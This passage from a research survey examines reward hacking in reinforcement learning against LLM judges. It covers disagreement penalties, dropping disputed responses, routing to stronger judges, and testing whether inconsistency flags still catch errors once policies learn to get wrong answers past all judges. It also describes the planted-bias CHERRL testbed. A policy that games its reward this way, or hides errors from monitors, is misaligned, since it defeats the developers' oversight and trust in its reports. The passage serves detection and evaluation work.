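The experiments above differ in their judges and tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much the rule matters. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on the same answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and five reward models scored them. In a final test on 120 of the problems, each rule picked one answer per problem.

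Selecting by the plain mean gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The worst-case rule, a penalty for uncertainty and a weighting based on the judges' correlated errors all reached 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120. The best single judge reached 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%, so all six rules failed on most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

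The rules differed more in how much they overrated the answers they picked. The best single judge inflated the winning score clearly more than the mean did. Every alternative except the weighting for correlated errors was worse than the mean. The worst-case rule and the uncertainty penalty therefore gave no more protection here than averaging.

Averaging itself did help. Compared with single judges, the five-model ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated its choices less.

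The test is limited because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, and best-of-32 applies much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning. Penalties might matter more once a policy has started producing unfamiliar outputs, as it did for Coste and colleagues. But the result agrees with the best-of-64 figures from Eisenstein and colleagues, where the mean also did at least as well as the conservative rules for the largest models.

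### Leaving disputed answers out

A developer can also ignore disputed responses instead of punishing them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with two LLM judges that scored its responses against a rubric. They replaced a response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group when its two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale. Under GRPO, this gives the disputed response an advantage of zero, so it doesn't change the policy.

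On HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, a policy trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores reached 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from training on DeepSeek alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreement between the two judges raised the score to 0.347. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied none of the reward in this run, graded the results.

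A small number of disputed scores can do a lot of harm to training, and removing them helps more than averaging them. Removing them also puts less pressure on the policy to avoid disagreement, because disputed answers aren't penalized. But a wrong answer that both judges score highly still gets its full reward, while one that only one judge scores highly now gets none, so the policy can still drift toward errors the judges share.

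### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Another option is to use a stronger judge when the first verdict is doubtful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and slower judge that reasons before answering. The reward model compares two responses and computes an uncertainty score, which, like the embedding-based estimate of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, measures how unfamiliar the comparison is. The score is close to 1 when the comparison resembles the training data and higher when it doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 decides if the score is above a threshold; otherwise the reward model's verdict stands.

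Like an inconsistency flag, the threshold marks verdicts that need checking, and it did better than chance. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate. With a threshold of 1.35, it sent 24% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy rose to 90.6%. Accuracy was only 88.2% when the same number were sent at random, and 92.3% when all of them were sent.

The gains in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of its comparisons. Sending 18% of the training comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the win rate to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when Xu and colleagues chose a similar number at random. Results on another benchmark, MT-Bench, were mixed.

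The router sends a comparison to the stronger judge only when the reward model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the reward model's confident errors are never rechecked. On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse answer often has a misleading style, a threshold of 1.30 sent 44% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 and gave 81.9% accuracy. Sending all of them would have given 88.1%. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore have been about 11 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on the 56% of comparisons that the reward model judged.

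During training, a wrong answer keeps its reward only if the reward model overrates it with low uncertainty or if DeepSeek-R1 also accepts it. Routing on unfamiliarity at least limits the first kind of error to answers that resemble the training data, where the reward model is usually more accurate. Routing on disagreement would be riskier, because after Zhou's training on the three-family panel, a router that acted only on split votes would have failed to send 73% of the wrong answers to a stronger judge.

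### A better policy and a worse flag

The case for penalties is that they make training safer without much extra compute. A developer needs several reward models instead of one, but a weak KL penalty is then enough where a single model would need a strong one. Some theory supports using ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain from optimizing a proxy carries over to the gold reward if the two are close on the base model's responses, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. But averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward only to the extent that the models' errors cancel.

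The argument against penalizing disagreement is that it makes the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose the judges in the reward accept 200 wrong answers on average, disagreeing visibly about 120 and agreeing on the other 80. If a penalty eliminates 110 of the visible errors and none of the others, the total falls by 55%, to 90. But a disagreement flag that used to catch 60% of the errors now catches only 11%.

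That example assumes the hidden errors stay at 80. In Zhou's experiment they multiplied, because accuracy stayed flat and the policy could earn more reward only by getting more wrong answers past all three judges. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the policy could also earn more by writing better responses, and it often did. Penalizing disagreement is therefore most useful when the policy can improve at the task and the judges mostly make different errors. When the policy can't do the task and the judges share a weakness, requiring them to agree can make matters worse.

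In either case, the developer can't take low disagreement after such training as a sign of low error, because the policy was directly rewarded for reducing disagreement.

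## How can a flag be tested again on optimized outputs?

To find out whether a flag still works after training, a developer has to check new outputs against gold labels. Labels from before training are a poor substitute, because a judge's error rates can change when the outputs change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used LLM judges to grade code patches from 35 public benchmark submissions, with the software's own tests as the reference. Li then used error rates measured on old versions of an agent to correct the verdicts on new versions. The correction raised the error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

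If a judge accepts a share $T$ of right answers, a share $F$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the corrected estimate of accuracy is $(q-F)/(T-F)$. Suppose $T$ is 80% and $F$ is 20% on the old outputs. After training, the policy is right half the time, $T is unchanged and $F$ has risen to 50%, so the judge accepts 65% of answers. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. The correction therefore increases the overestimate from 15 points to 25.

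Some developers monitor a judge by rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs. This check detects changes in the judge, but here only the policy has changed.

### The test step by step

1. Before training, fix every detail of the flag, including the number of tries, the temperature, the wording, any outside judges and the threshold. Save the starting policy and further checkpoints at regular intervals.
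2. Draw outputs from every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. Use both training prompts and new ones, and report them separately, because a policy can memorize which wrong answers a judge accepts.
3. Label the outputs with a source that played no part in the reward, such as Zhou's hidden exact-match check.
4. Run the judge and the flag on the outputs without adjusting either.
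5. For each checkpoint, report recall, the false-alarm rate, the error rate of unflagged verdicts and the AUROC. Together they show whether the flag's ranking, its threshold or only the share of wrong verdicts has changed.

Using the same prompts matters because averages can hide failures. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared small policies' answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. On some prompts, the learned reward rose while an outside judge's score fell. In 3 of the 12 training settings, this happened on individual prompts but never in the checkpoint averages.

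### Why accepted and rejected outputs need separate figures

A judge can make one kind of error far more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so its overall error rate of 4.7% is a poor estimate of either.

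Training against a judge also changes the mix of errors, which can change a flag's overall recall even if the flag works as well as before on each kind of error. Suppose a flag catches 40% of false acceptances and 80% of false rejections. If the judge makes 50 errors of each kind before training, overall recall is 60%. If it makes 95 false acceptances and 5 false rejections afterward, overall recall is 42%. The overall false-alarm rate can shift in the same way, so the report needs separate false-alarm rates for correct acceptances and correct rejections.

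### Why the test needs a control policy

Judges' errors can change even when no one is optimizing outputs against the judges. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, Li found that judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable configurations (average rank correlation 0.94). Presumably no one had trained those agents against Li's judges.

A before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effects of the judge's reward with those of a more capable policy or a new writing style. To separate them, a control policy can be trained with the same starting model, algorithm, prompts and number of steps, but with gold labels as the reward. If the flag's recall falls by 20 points for the policy trained on the judge and by 15 for the control, the judge's reward accounts for only about 5 points of the drop. Wang and Zhou used similar controls to study acceptance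 rates, but not to test a flag.

The control will probably become more accurate, so its remaining mistakes may come from harder problems. Comparing the two policies on prompts that both get wrong would remove part of the difference in difficulty.

### How many labels the test needs

Recall depends only on the judge's errors, so the number of errors matters more than the number of outputs. To distinguish a recall of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each checkpoint needs about

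$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

errors, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For recalls of 60% and 30%, this gives $(1.38 + 0.56)^2/0.09$, or about 42 errors. If a fifth of verdicts are wrong, a developer needs about 210 labelled outputs per checkpoint.

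Detecting a smaller change takes many more labels. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 390 errors, or 1,950 outputs at the same error rate. The starting policy may also need more labels than later checkpoints. If only 5% of verdicts on its outputs are wrong, finding 42 errors takes about 840 outputs. To measure recall on false acceptances alone, the developer needs 42 false acceptances.

The formula assumes independent errors, but errors often cluster. In Zhu's experiment, three of 13 questions accounted for 46 of the judge's 85 errors. Allowing for this clustering, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is 5.5% to 15.5%, about 2.4 times as wide as it would be with independent errors. Testing many prompts with one output each is therefore better than testing a few prompts with many outputs.

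Training runs vary too. Afrin and Shihab recommend treating the run, not the prompt, as the unit of evidence, since all the outputs of one trained policy share its training history. Even if recall fell in three out of three runs, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. If it fell in six out of six, the p-value would be 0.03.

### When the gold label is wrong

Gold labels also contain errors. Lyu and colleagues compared their automatic maths checker with a blind hand audit of 200 responses and found five disagreements. In all five, the checker marked a correct answer wrong because the policy had not put it in the box where the checker looked. If several judges accept such an answer, they are right, but the incorrect label makes them appear to share an error that no inconsistency flag could catch.

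Even a low rate of such mistakes can distort a comparison. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a flag has 60% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. If the label marks 5% of the right answers as wrong, 45 correct acceptances count as errors, and the flag fires on 9 of them. Measured recall is 69 out of 145, or 48%. If 600 of the 1,000 accepted answers are wrong after training, the same calculation gives 59%. The flag seems to have improved, but its actual recall is still 60%. Measured recall rose because mislabeled right answers make up a smaller share of the counted errors.

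Numerical scores have the same problem. Subtracting a noisy label from each judge's score gives every judge the same extra error, so Afrin and Shihab could not tell label noise from an error shared by the whole panel.

A second label removes the extra error. Let $\bar e$ again be the panel's average error. If the two labels have errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ that average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, then

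$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

because every product that contains a label error averages zero. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the two-label estimates stayed within 0.004 of the true variance however noisy the labels were.

For right-or-wrong labels, the counterpart is to count an answer as wrong only when two independent labels both reject it. If each label marks 5% of right answers as wrong, both do so on only 0.25%, and the measured recall before training would rise from 48% back to 59%.

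Independent labels are hard to find. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, so LLM judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different methods, such as an exact check and a judge that wasn't used in training. When they compared two reward models from different families as possible sources of labels, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

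### A guarantee that needed 100,000 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also used the two-label idea to build a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on how much a panel overrates the answer it selects. For each prompt, they take two answers and compute the difference between the panel's errors on them, once with each label. Taking differences cancels the panel's general leniency on the prompt. Half the average product of the two differences estimates the variance of the panel's error. To get a guarantee, they add a safety margin, which in their setting is

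$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}$$

for $m$ pairs of answers.

They tried this on grade-school maths, with an exact-match check as one label and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, selection rule and number of candidates, the limit was as wide as the scoring scale allowed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

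Measuring recall needs far fewer labels than the certificate because it estimates the share of errors the flag catches instead of guaranteeing a limit on the largest errors. The certificate also assumes that the answers it covers come from the same distribution as the labelled pairs, so a developer would need new labelled pairs whenever training changed the policy.

### Planting a known weakness

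A developer can avoid part of the labelling problem by building the judge's error into the experiment. CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the testbed introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, does this by adding a bonus to an LLM judge's score:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the response, such as self-praise or a particular phrase, and 0 otherwise. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts earning the bonus instead of improving its answers.

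They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which two measures pass their thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step. For self-praise on an instruction-following task, the onset is step 478, and all 12 pairs give a step between 478 and 492. For a planted preference about format, the range is 301 to 443, so a flag's timing shouldn't be judged against a single step there.

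To test a flag in CHERRL, a developer could count a response as wrongly accepted if it reaches the passing score only because of the bonus. With a passing score of 0.7, for example, a response with a clean score of 0.4 passes if it contains the feature. The developer would then compare the flag's recall on such responses before and after the onset. CHERRL's runs without a planted bias can serve as a partial control, although their reward comes from the clean judge instead of gold labels.

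The current design would largely decide the result. The second judge will probably detect an obvious feature every time, so resampling should miss the error, while an outside judge without the bonus should disagree. Varying the planted error would be more informative. The bonus could apply on only 50% or 80% of tries, as in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, or the developer could plant the same bias in one, several or all members of a panel. These variations would show how repeatable or widely shared an error has to be before the flag stops working.

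The researchers tested other kinds of detectors but did not test an inconsistency flag. Their best detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs, placed the onset 20 steps off on average over six runs. An inconsistency flag could be tested the same way, by comparing the step at which its firing rate changes with the known onset.

The clean score itself comes from an LLM judge. In a small check, it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any mistakes the clean judge makes are also part of the reward, so the policy may learn to exploit them without widening the gap.

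A flag could be tested in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, which have a gold checker and use weaknesses that real judges already have. Every 10 steps, they draw 200 outputs on problems held out of training. They date the onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of outputs that show a pattern and are wrong but accepted is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. That can be as few as ten outputs, so testing a flag's recall near the onset would require drawing several times 200. One of their judges almost never accepts any of the patterns, so its runs would show how much a flag changes without this kind of exploitation.

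### Tasks with no gold label

Essays and advice have no answer key, and statistics computed from the judge's verdicts alone can't replace one. Zhu examined a common reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses varied in quality. If training makes a policy's outputs more alike, the coefficient can fall without the judge becoming less accurate.

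That leaves human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human verdicts as the truth and describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set and include that set's uncertainty in the final interval. The corrections can be unstable when the labelled set is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), and they can be biased if the labelled responses differ from the ones under test. The labelled outputs should therefore be a random sample from the checkpoint being tested. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) samples this way in its tests, using human labels for 5% to 40% of items and at least 15 items each time.

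Adding the judge's verdicts to the analysis saves little human labelling. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, the verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%, about as much as nine more labels would.

A sample of that size is too small to measure recall well. If 16 of 80 verdicts are wrong and the flag catches 10 of them, the 95% interval for recall runs from 39% to 82%. But a small sample is enough to tell whether unflagged acceptances are safe to trust. If people check 60 of them at random and find no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If they find 20 errors, the rate is probably between 23% and 46%, and the developer should stop relying on the flag. People can't estimate this rate or the recall by checking only flagged answers.

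Optimized outputs can fool people too. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make human evaluators accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. Labellers therefore need the time and material to check an answer's claims, or they may make the same errors as the judge.

Developers can also use human labels to improve training. Moya and colleagues used correctness labels on some accepted answers to correct the training updates, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in a language model. But the policy can learn from labels used in training, so testing the flag requires a separate set of labels.
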